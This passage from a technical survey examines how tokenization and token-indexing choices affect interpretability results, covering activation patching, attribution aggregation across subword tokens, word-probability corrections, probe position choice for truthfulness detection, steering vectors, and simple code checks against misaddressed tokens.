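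The closest case in patching is a layer-indexing error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patches activations from a run with a correct answer into a run with an incorrect one. One of its models, StableLM-2, stores its layers under a different name in the software, and the code paired each of these layers with the wrong source activation. The patch inserted almost fully processed information at every layer, so recovery was equally high in all layers and exceeded what should have been the maximum.

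The paper identifies this as an artefact and excludes StableLM-2 from its causal conclusion, so this demonstrated fault in the experiment's code did not lead to a false finding. The impossible values made the fault easy to notice, whereas a patch that is one token off often gives a small, believable effect.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) is unusually open about such errors and lists five bugs in its own code. None involved a token index, but according to the paper, one would have produced a false conclusion. When the code loaded the model OLMo 3, it left an attention weight unfilled, so the activations at the last position were identical for different prompts. A routine comparison of two prompts exposed the bug.

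## How do token boundaries change attribution scores and the output being measured?

To patch a word split into several tokens, a researcher has to choose one of its positions. Input attribution scores every position, so the researcher instead has to choose how to combine the tokens' scores into one score for the word. Researchers face a similar choice at the output, where they often measure the score of a single token even though the answer is a longer word. These choices can change a finding even when every token index is correct.

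### Sum, maximum or mean

Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and an attribution method scores each token of "The slow film was unwatchable and dull" for its contribution to the verdict "negative". The tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three tokens. The scores are constructed for illustration:

| The | slow | film | was | un | watch | able | and | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
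| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The rank of "unwatchable" depends on how the researcher combines its pieces:

| Rule | "unwatchable" | "dull" | "slow" | Rank of "unwatchable" | Total for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.28 | first | 1.51 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | second | 1.06 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 | third | 1.01 |

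Only the sum keeps the property, which integrated gradients and some other methods have, that the scores add up to the change in output from a neutral baseline. If $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$, $f(x)$ the output and $f(x_0)$ the output on the baseline, then

$$\sum_{\text{words } w}\ \sum_{i \in w} \phi_i = \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

Summing the scores of a word's pieces has drawbacks too. Scores of +0.5 and −0.4 add up to only 0.1, the same kind of cancellation that affects edge scores summed over positions. If a method's scores are never negative, as when it uses the size of the gradient at each token, summing biases the totals towards words with many pieces.

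### Two studies, two rules

Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, uses the sum. The study compares two models that flag biased sentences in the news, using a method called SHAP. SHAP estimates each token's Shapley value, which is the token's average effect on the output when it joins a subset $S$ of the full set of tokens $F$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

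Ghosh groups tokens into words using the tokenizer's boundary markers and the original text, adds up the token values in each word, and corrects grouping errors. The corrections matter because tokenizers like RoBERTa's mark a new word by the space before it. In *the "bloated" budget*, the space comes before the opening quotation mark, so code that starts a new word only at a space would merge both quotation marks with "bloated" and count the result as a different word from "bloated" elsewhere.

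The study then averages each word's absolute scores across sentences to find the words that most influence each model. For one model, the top words include "heartlessness" and "flippantly". The tokenizer probably splits such rare words, so summing the scores of their pieces may have raised their rank. But the words are also strongly judgmental, which could explain their high rank, and the ranking alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

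*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict which words people consider important, using the attention weights of the language model BERT. Each word gets the score of its highest-scoring token. This prevents many small scores from adding up to a large one, but it still favours words split into several tokens when the scores are noisy. If token scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, a single-token word would score 0.5 on average and a three-token word 0.75.

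Splitting also affects how the study compares its network with thirteen other methods. For those methods, Mihaila marks the $K$ highest-scoring tokens as important, where $K$ is the average number of words that people marked. $K$ is 3 for film reviews, so if the three pieces of "unwatchable" score highest, the method finds only that word. The new network avoids this problem by using a fixed threshold. Part of its advantage could come from this difference in cut-off, although the size of any such effect is unknown.

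### Why the sum is not the word's own score

Adding up the scores of a word's tokens preserves the total, but the word can still get a different share from the one it would get as a single token. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both words of "hardly surprising" are complete. If each word is one token, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the tokenizer splits "surprising" into three pieces, the model needs all four tokens. Each is equally likely to be the last one added, so each gets 1/4. The sum for "surprising" rises to 3/4, and the score for "hardly" falls to 1/4.

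The alternative is to treat the word as one unit from the start. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this with a method that divides every activation vector into one component per input token. They keep the attention weights and neuron activations fixed, carry the components through the layers, and measure how much each contributes to the final logit. For word scores, they give all the tokens of a word a single component. They show the results for two prompts, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is":

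| Word | Token scores | Sum | Score as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |

Summing token scores and scoring each word as a unit give the same total for each prompt, apart from rounding, so the differences come from moving credit between words. When scored as a unit, "Darrieux" loses about a third of its summed score and "Danielle" gains about 40%, so no fixed correction can convert sums into word scores. Averaging the token scores would be misleading here because it gives "Darrieux" 2.02, just below the 2.09 for "mother", although "Darrieux" scores far higher as a unit (4.12 against 2.29).

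Part of the difference probably comes from how the method divides each neuron's output, giving every component a positive share, with the shares adding up to 1. If a neuron responded equally to all components, "Darrieux" would get 3 of 11 shares when scored as tokens but only 1 of 8 when scored as a word. This would explain why "The", "of" and "is" gain a little in the word version, but not why "Danielle" gains.

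Hong and colleagues tested the accuracy of their scores on tokens to allow a fair comparison with other methods, so their tests do not show whether the word scores are more accurate than sums of token scores.

### Masking part of a word

Many attribution methods remove or mask parts of the input and measure how the output changes. When a word is split into several tokens, removing one of them can create text that no writer would produce. Removing "un" from "unwatchable" leaves "watchable", which reverses the meaning. Removing "able" leaves "unwatch". Removing "watch" turns "The slow film was unwatchable and dull" into "The slow film was unable and dull", so the score for "watch" measures the effect of replacing "unwatchable" with an unrelated word.

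As Mihaila notes, removing tokens creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the unusual text itself may cause a change in the output. This can also happen when whole words are removed, but removing only part of a word makes it worse. If a method keeps or masks each token at random with equal probability, three quarters of its inputs will contain only part of a three-token word. Adding up the tokens' scores afterwards doesn't remove the influence of those inputs.

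Removing one token at a time can also give sums that are far too small or too large. Suppose a three-token name raises the output by 1:

- **Any one piece is enough to identify the name:** removing a single piece changes nothing, so all three scores are 0 and their sum is 0.
- **The model needs every piece:** removing any piece lowers the output by 1, so the sum is 3.

Masking the whole name gives 1 in both cases.

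### Does finer splitting limit what masking can recover?

Splitting words also gives a masking method more possibilities to distinguish. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat masking as communication. Each masked input is a query, and the model's output provides a limited amount of information about which features matter. If $k$ of $d$ features matter and every combination is equally likely, identifying the right one takes

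$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k} \text{ bits}.$$

If each query provides at most $C$ bits, a method needs at least about $H/C$ queries to give a reliable answer, however it analyses the results. A 12-word sentence with two relevant words has 66 possible pairs, so $H$ is 6.0 bits. If the tokenizer splits every word in two and the method has to find all four relevant tokens among the 24, there are 10,626 possible combinations and $H$ is 13.4 bits. At 0.1 bits per query, the minimum rises from about 60 queries to about 134.

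Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on simulated data and an image. In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, an exhaustive search began to succeed near the theoretical limit, while simpler calculations like those in popular masking methods needed more queries. For the image, they used 300 queries and divided it into more and more regions. The recovered map of important regions matched the true one well with far fewer than 150 regions, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300.

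The paper extends the argument to text and to TokenSHAP, a masking method for language models, but leaves experiments to future work. The argument also applies mainly to methods that treat tokens as unrelated. If the researcher groups the 24 tokens back into 12 words before masking, the number of combinations returns to 66.

### The first piece of an answer

An attribution score also depends on which output researchers measure. They often use the logit of one token, or the difference between two logits, because a model predicts one token at a time. If the answer has several tokens, the usual shortcut is to measure only the first.

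Comparing the logits of only the first tokens fails completely when two answers begin with the same token. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Austria" into "Austr" and "ia", and "Australia" into "Austr" and "alia". The logit difference between the first tokens is zero in every run, and so is every patching effect and attribution score. A researcher might conclude that no part of the model distinguishes the two countries.

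A less obvious error occurs when the answer's first token can also begin words outside the comparison. If the right answer is "Nuuk" and its first token is "Nu", a patch that makes the model more likely to write "Nuremberg" also raises the score. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) note in *The Unheard Alternative* that some earlier attribution studies used only single-token answers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a token that is a complete word can also begin a longer one.

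### From token probability to word probability

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives the probability that the text continues with those tokens, whether or not the word ends there. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that this is not the word's probability when the tokenizer marks only the beginnings of words, as the GPT, Pythia and Mistral tokenizers do. With such a tokenizer, only the next token shows whether a word has ended. The paper calls the usual calculation a widespread "bug" in studies of language.

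For a word $w$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, their corrected probability is

$$p(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}) \cdot \frac{B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}},$$

where $s_{<i}$ is all the text before token $i$. $B_{\text{after}}$ is the probability that the token after the word begins a new word or is punctuation, and $B_{\text{before}}$ is the same probability at the word's own first position.

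Suppose a text ends in "the old", and the model gives 0.80 to tokens that begin a new word and 0.20 to tokens that continue "old", as in "older". It gives "student" a probability of 0.08. After "student", it gives 0.60 to a new word and 0.40 to a continuation such as "students". The corrected probability that the next word is "student" is $0.08 \times 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.06$. Multiplying by 0.60 excludes longer words that start with "student", and dividing by 0.80 limits the calculation to cases in which "old" is complete.

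Conti and colleagues were the first to use this correction in attribution. They study how speech translation models choose grammatical gender in cases where English does not show it, such as "student" in Italian. The masculine form is "studente", a single token. The feminine "studentessa" consists of that token and "ssa". In one example, the model wrote the feminine form:

| Word | Product of token probabilities | Corrected probability |
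|---|---|---|
| studentessa (chosen) | 0.899 | not given |
| studente | 0.908 | 0.004 |

The uncorrected probabilities make the rejected word look more likely than the chosen one. They also add up to 1.807, but the probabilities of two alternative words in the same position can't total more than 1. The rejected word's 0.908 includes almost all the cases in which the model goes on to write "ssa".

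To find which parts of the recording influenced the choice, Conti and colleagues mask random parts of the audio and measure how far the chosen word's share of the two words' combined probability falls:

$$S = r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{masked}}, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}}{p_{\text{chosen}} + p_{\text{alternative}}},$$

where $r_{\text{full}}$ is the share with the complete audio and $r_{\text{masked}}$ the share with parts of it masked. Suppose a mask makes the model switch to the masculine form, with a probability of 0.90 for "studente" and then 0.10 for "ssa". With uncorrected probabilities, $S$ is about 0.41. With corrected ones, it is about 0.90 (assuming that the model always ends the word after "ssa"). The uncorrected calculation would thus miss more than half of the effect.

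Such cases were rare in their data, with fewer than ten in which the uncorrected calculation ranked the rejected form above the chosen one. They also removed the highest-scoring parts of the audio and counted how often the translation changed gender. The two calculations did not differ significantly on this test for any of the three target languages. This is a demonstrated fault in a common measurement, but it distorted only a few explanations here and did not change the overall result.

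Another common adjustment takes the $n$-th root of the product of the token probabilities for a word of $n$ tokens. This compensates for length but doesn't account for whether the word has ended. It performed significantly worse than both alternatives on French.

### What a string gains from being a single token

Even with a correct formula, a model's probability for a string depends on how the tokenizer splits it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect by comparing tokens on either side of the vocabulary size limit. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens to the vocabulary in order. If the limit is 32,000, the last tokens added are very similar to the next ones in line, which are left out. A sudden change in probability at the limit is therefore probably an effect of being in the vocabulary. Comparing common single-token words with rare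 split words would not isolate this effect, because common words are more likely anyway.

The researchers trained their own models so that they would know which tokens had just missed the vocabulary cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the cutoff had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. This difference of 2.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that being a single token makes a string about 17 times more likely. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

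A perfect model would show no gap, but more training did not close it. In the small model, the gap fell sharply at first and then slowly grew. The models with 340 million and 850 million parameters had similar gaps, which suggests that making a model larger may not be enough to eliminate the effect. But all the models were small by current standards and most of the experiments used only English, so the results may not apply to the models that researchers usually study.

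The bias matters most when a study compares the probabilities of different answers. If one city's name is a single token and another's is split in two, a 1-nat difference in their log-probabilities could come from the tokenizer rather than from what the model has learned about the cities. Patching compares two runs, so a constant gap in log-probability cancels out if the score is a log-probability, but not if it is a probability. For example, a patch that doubles the probability of both answers would raise a single-token answer from 0.10 to 0.20, an effect of 0.10. It would raise an answer that is 1 nat, or 2.7 times, less likely from 0.037 to 0.074, an effect of only 0.037.

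### Finding the token where an answer goes wrong

In a long answer, the researcher must first choose which output token to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study why models fail on standard tests. For each failure, they look for the first token where the answer goes wrong and choose an alternative that would have kept it correct. They then attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input tokens. In one case, a model had to write without commas but put one after "In the land of thy golden halls", so the target is the comma and the alternative is "and".

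Four language models each proposed a target token, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. The table gives the percentage of cases with such agreement:

| Test | Same token | Within three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (programming) | 57.4 | 86.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 89.2 |
| MATH | 56.0 | 88.0 |

People approved between 86% and 97% of the proposals that agreed within three tokens, and the approval rates use the same tolerance.

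Attribution explains the choice of token at exactly one position, so exact agreement is the relevant figure, although a tolerance of three tokens is reasonable for finding the part of an answer that went wrong. One token before the comma, the model was generating the word "halls". Attribution at that position would show which parts of the prompt led to "halls", and the instruction about commas might have no influence on it. On MATH, more than a third of the cases that agree within three tokens do not agree on the exact token.

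The final targets are probably more precise than these percentages suggest, because people could correct the models' proposals. Tan and colleagues also kept a case only if replacing the target with the alternative corrected the answer. This is direct evidence that the position matters, although a change one or two tokens earlier might sometimes work too. This requirement was the main reason they excluded cases. They kept 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test, so their results apply mainly to mistakes that changing a single token can fix.

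A shared first token can also put an error label in the wrong place. The instructions for GAIA2, a test of AI agents, require models to mark the first token of a wrong tool name. If an agent calls "create_file" instead of "create_event", and both names begin with the token "create", that token is correct. The error begins at the first token that differs, and a logit difference can separate the two tools only at that position.

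## How much does a probe's result depend on the token it reads?

A probe usually learns from one vector per example. To test whether a model represents a property, such as whether its answer is correct, the researcher has to choose which token's vector to use. In published comparisons, this choice changes accuracy from 33% to 91% on one task and hardly affects it on others.

### The usual choices

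Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city." A probe for correctness could read several positions, and each choice rests on an assumption:

| Position | Token in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | the question mark | The model represents whether it can answer before it starts writing |
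| Last generated token | the final full stop | Attention has carried the relevant information to the end |
| Exact answer | last token of "Hartford" | The signal is strongest at the words that make the answer right or wrong |
| Average over the answer | every token | Each token carries some of the signal, and the rest averages out |

The last token of the question comes before the answer, so its vector is the same whether the model goes on to write "Hartford" or "Boston". A probe trained on that vector can predict how often the model gets such questions right, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

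For ready-made statements, researchers often read the final punctuation mark. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the full stop in sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." This token can attend to the whole sentence and is the same in every example. How much information the punctuation mark holds may depend on the layer. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 performed well when the activations of every token except the question mark were set to zero, but only in layer 4 and the last five layers.

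### Truthfulness at the exact answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared these positions in the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ten datasets include trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and pronoun resolution. The models wrote answers of any length, and a linear probe then predicted whether each answer was correct.

They define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct. The code found these tokens with simple rules when the set of possible answers was finite. For open questions, it searched the text for the reference answer. If that failed, it prompted Mistral 7B up to five times to extract the short answer and checked that the result occurred in the text. The researchers dropped examples with no valid extraction.

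The table gives the AUROC for the two chat models on three datasets. The exact answer row uses the answer's last token, which did better than its first.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
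| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The gain over the last generated token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. The signal is strong just after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and rises again towards the end. The token just after the answer did about as well as the answer's last token, so an index one position too high would have made little difference here.

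For open questions, the code found right answers by matching the reference but used a language model to extract most wrong ones. If the extracted strings often included an extra word or punctuation mark, the last token would differ between the two classes, and the probe could learn that difference. This is plausible, but the results give no evidence of it. It is also unlikely to explain the whole gain, because probing the exact answer also worked best on Winobias, where the answer is one of two professions and simple rules were presumably enough to extract it.

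### When the end of an answer is a poor place to read

The last generated token can be far from the answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that Llama 3.1 8B often wrote until it reached the 30-token limit, while Mistral 7B usually stopped after one sentence. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes", so the probe's position determines which claim it reads.

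Wang and colleagues therefore read the last token of the first sentence, which requires neither a reference answer nor a second model. Averaged over datasets, this improved every detection method they tried, with much larger gains for Llama than for Mistral. Right and wrong answers also formed more distinct groups. The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.006 to 0.101 for Llama's answers to TriviaQA, but it stayed near zero on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

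Stopping early suits short factual answers, but later tokens can help when the answer contains several steps of reasoning. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on complete answers by Qwen2.5 7B to difficult exam questions, then tested it on the beginnings of answers. AUROC was 4.9 points higher when the detector had all of the answer's tokens than when it had only the first 5%.

Averaging over tokens does not reliably improve on reading the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the last token with the average and with the maximum over tokens, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons. The average was slightly better for sentiment, by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not significant.

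On longer texts, other rules can work better than using the last token's vector. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 ways of turning a passage's token vectors into one, for 17 concepts in three models. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Using the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, against 0.780 for the best rule. The gap is small partly because every rule scored above 0.90 on six easy concepts. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal also cut passages to length, which could leave an arbitrary word at the end and may have put the last token at a disadvantage.

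One of the 19 rules was meant to select words by their grammatical role, but because of a fault in the code, it selected none in any passage and averaged all the tokens instead. Its scores looked normal and were identical to those of the plain average. Agarwal reports the fault and does not count the rule as a separate one, so the fault did not lead to a false finding.

### Tokens at which no claim has been made

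Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the assumption that the last token holds the whole signal. They split a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into "The city of Riga is in", which is not yet a claim, and "Latvia", which completes the claim. When they applied common last-token probes to every token, the probes confidently labelled words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false.

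"Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Ecuador" have identical vectors up to and including "in", so any probe gives both the same score there. In a dataset of only such pairs, the AUROC at "in" is exactly 0.5. A researcher who indexes one token too early, reading "in" instead of "Latvia", would get this null result at every layer and might conclude that the model does not represent whether statements about cities are true. If the AUROC at "in" is above 0.5, the statements are not properly paired and something in their beginnings predicts the label. For instance, the true statements may be about better-known cities.

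The probes confidently label "the" and "of", so running a last-token probe along a text cannot show where a false claim begins. These labels don't prove that the same probes are wrong at the last token, because the probes never saw such words in training.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that looks for the relevant tokens itself. It learns in three stages:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of token vectors with one label, and train a classifier on the assumption that at least one vector in a positive bag carries the signal.
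2. Score all tokens with this classifier. Label a token positive only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim.
3. Train a second classifier on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The method trains one such probe for each of three classes: true, false and neither. The third class covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The tests covered 16 models and about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes did not find a direction for truth that transferred reliably, and in some settings they did worse than prompting the model. The new method also differs from them in its number of classes and how it expresses uncertainty, so the choice of token explains only part of any difference in results.

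### Two sources of the signal

Even when probes read the exact answer, they can draw on different information. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it didn't.

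Sorting examples by whether the verdict changes guarantees some difference between the groups, so the other two tests matter more:

- **Replacing the key words:** for correct answers, they swapped the question's key words for those of another question, which should make the answer look wrong. The probe's verdict changed much more often for question-anchored examples.
- **Removing the question:** they ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions shifted substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed nearly constant for the others.

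Answers in the question-anchored group were more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. This fits the idea that the model compares an answer with the question when it has learned the fact, and otherwise uses features of the answer itself. Detection methods that treat the two groups differently raised AUROC by up to 10%.

As a control, Luo and colleagues blocked randomly chosen question tokens, which changed the probe's predictions very little. An indexing error that made the code miss the key words would have much the same effect. Nearly every example would then count as answer-anchored, and the researcher could conclude that the model hardly uses the question.

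### First piece, last piece or average

To probe a split word for a word-level property, such as grammatical case, the researcher has to choose which pieces to use or how to combine them. Ács, Kádár and Kornai tested nine ways of doing this in nine languages in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021). They used mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two models in which every token can attend to every other. The table gives percentage scores for mBERT at layer 6. "Learned weights" means that a small network computes how much each piece counts.

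| Task | First piece | Last piece | Average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, case of nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Czech, gender of adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| English, verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Arabic, case of nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Finnish, part of speech | 90.1 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Finnish, names | 95.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.3 |

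Finnish marks case at the end of the word, and mBERT's tokenizer splits 67% of Finnish words but only 14% of English ones. A researcher who probed only the first piece of each word could conclude that mBERT barely represents Finnish case. The gap between first and last pieces is largest in the lower layers, where probes of the last piece were up to eight times as accurate on Finnish case. For recognizing names, the choice of piece makes almost no difference. Arabic case is the only grammatical task on which probing the first piece works better than probing the last. Ács and colleagues suggest that the preceding word, often a preposition, may be a better guide to Arabic case than the ending. They recommend trying at least three methods of choosing or combining pieces, especially for languages other than English.

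*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) also reports that probes for grammatical properties are more accurate on a word's last piece than on the average of its pieces. Mean accuracy across languages and tasks was 82.6% with the last piece and 75.3% with the average for mT5, and 82.9% and 76.4% for ByT5, which uses single bytes as tokens.

In models that generate text, the first piece is at a greater disadvantage because it cannot attend to the rest of the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reads the last piece, citing the work described earlier on how models assemble split words. For properties that depend on the word's ending, being off by one piece can distort a probe's result more than most deliberate choices between methods.

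### Copying a word's label to its pieces

Some experiments train or test a probe on every token, even though people labelled words or longer spans. The code then has to project the labels onto tokens, often by giving each token the label of its word.

Reading the first token can create contradictory labels in a model that generates text. Suppose a probe predicts the continent of "Austria" and "Australia", which share the first token "Austr" in the previous section's example. After the same preceding text, the vector at "Austr" is identical for both countries, but the label is Europe for one and Oceania for the other. If the two countries are equally common, the probe can be right at most half the time at that token.

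The mistakes then lower the overall score. Let a share $q$ of the words have two pieces, and suppose the probe is always right at a word's last piece and right half the time at the first piece of a split word. Its accuracy over tokens is

$$\frac{1 + q/2}{1 + q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 83%, although the probe classifies every complete word correctly. The model will therefore appear to represent the property less well in a language with more split words. Labelling only the last piece of each word and excluding the others from both training and testing avoids this.

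The same problem affects labels for false statements. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares false tokens with others by mapping the character positions of false spans onto tokens, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates detectors against a score for every token. Suppose a model writes 1913 when the right year is 1912. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the year into "191" and "3", so the mapping marks "191" as false, even though the correct answer contains the same token with the same vector. A detector that sees the complete answer before scoring it could learn this label, but a probe on the model's own activations at "191" could not. This is a plausible but undocumented source of error in such comparisons.

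### Steering vectors from different prompts

A steering vector is often the difference between two average activations, so it also depends on the token at which the researcher reads them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted online in 2026, compared seven kinds of prompt for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts differ in whether they include an instruction, five worked examples and an answer such as "Yes" or "A". Braun read the answer token if the prompt included an answer, and otherwise read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the answer.

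Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the two kinds of prompt:

| Prompts compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both include the answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Neither includes the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All pairs | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The lowest value must therefore come from a pair read at different positions. Braun suggests that producing an answer and producing the token after it require different computations. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate position. Vectors read at the same kind of position had similarities as low as 0.25, so the wording of the prompt matters too.

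Despite these differences, every kind of prompt shifted the model towards the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind were usually easy with the others. However, the correlations between the vectors' effects on individual questions were much more mixed, with some below zero, so similar averages don't mean that the vectors do the same thing. All seven pushed between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way. Braun tested every vector on prompts in one format, which may have favoured vectors made from that format.

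### When the token gives the label away

A probe that reads too early can miss a property that the model represents. It can also score high without detecting the property if the token at the chosen position differs between the classes.

Reading at an answer token carries this risk. Suppose "Yes" is the answer that matches a behaviour in 80% of the questions, and the researcher trains a probe to separate matching from non-matching answers. A probe that only recognizes the word "Yes" will be right 80% of the time, even at the input to the first layer, where the vector contains nothing but the token. The steering vector has the same flaw. If $e_{\text{Yes}}$ and $e_{\text{No}}$ are the parts of the activations that represent the two words, and $p$ is the share of questions for which "Yes" matches, the difference between the averages contains

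$$(2p - 1)\,(e_{\text{Yes}} - e_{\text{No}}).$$

This term is zero when $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.8$ the vector contains 0.6 times the difference between the words. Adding the vector makes the model output "Yes" more often, whatever the question. The example is constructed, but Braun cites earlier work that attributes much of the variation in steering between questions to this kind of bias.

The last generated token can also reveal whether an answer is correct. Suppose 80% of correct answers finish within the length limit and end in an end-of-turn marker, but only 40% of wrong answers do. A probe that detects only the marker would have an AUROC of $(1 + 0.8 - 0.4)/2 = 0.70$. This score would not look suspicious, because it is close to the 0.71 for Mistral's last token on TriviaQA in the earlier table. There is no evidence that the marker explains Mistral's score.

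*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) probes for abstract rules and trains a second probe to predict the last visible token, which measures how much the vectors reveal about the token itself. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements, which end in a full stop, with prompts that ask whether a statement is correct and end in a colon. To check whether the final token affected the comparison, they replaced the colon with a full stop and got consistent results in the layers where the direction for truth emerges.

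A token's position can be as informative as its identity. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines methods that use a model's internal state to detect when a caption mentions an object that is not in the image. A baseline that uses only the position of the object's first token in the caption did about as well as these methods, and was best or second best for some models. The scores of four of the methods were also highly correlated with position. These scores may therefore partly measure how far into the caption an object appears, although correlation alone does not prove this.

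A probe that reads the same token in every example can still rely on other shortcuts. Poulis and colleagues trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B to read the final full stop of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. They had probably learned whether the city and country belong together. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers also worked on negated statements.

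## Which checks catch a misaddressed token before it becomes a finding?

Reading the wrong token has already undermined one published interpretation. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, the study with the StableLM-2 patching error, adds a right or a wrong answer to each of 300 questions and compares the activations at the answer. Its author chose answers that should have been single tokens in every model tested, but Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer split several of the financial and medical ones, so the code read a token partway through them. Probes on Qwen2 scored 50%, which is chance, while probes on the six other models peaked at 74% to 85%. Qwen2 therefore looked too small to process the facts, although the smaller Llama 3.2 1B showed the effect.

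The revised version of July 2026 gives the splitting of answers into several tokens as a plausible explanation for the Qwen2 result, and no longer treats that result as evidence of a minimum model size. The fault in the experiment's code is demonstrated, but it is unknown whether the original interpretation was also false, because the paper does not repeat the measurement at the correct tokens. A one-line check that stops the run when an answer has more than one token would have prevented the problem.

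### Checks on the tokens

The cheapest checks need no model. In the pseudocode below, `assert` stops the program if the statement after it is false.

```
enc = tokenizer(prompt, with offsets)      # encode once
save(enc.ids)
run the model on enc.ids                   # not on the text

span = tokens that overlap (start, end)
assert decode(enc.ids[span]), without outer spaces, == intended text
position = last token of span

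assert number of BOS tokens in enc.ids == expected number

assert length(source.ids) == length(target.ids)
assert positions where source.ids and target.ids differ == intended positions

save(library versions, tokenizer version, template settings)
```

**Saving the token IDs** keeps a record of what the model received. If a later rerun of the experiment produces different IDs, the tokenizer has changed, even if the decoded text is the same. For text that a model wrote, the code should save the IDs during generation, because retokenization can change them. Researchers can also use the IDs to check whether any text was cut off. By default, TransformerLens truncates a prompt that exceeds the model's maximum length, and index −1 then selects a token from the middle of the original prompt.

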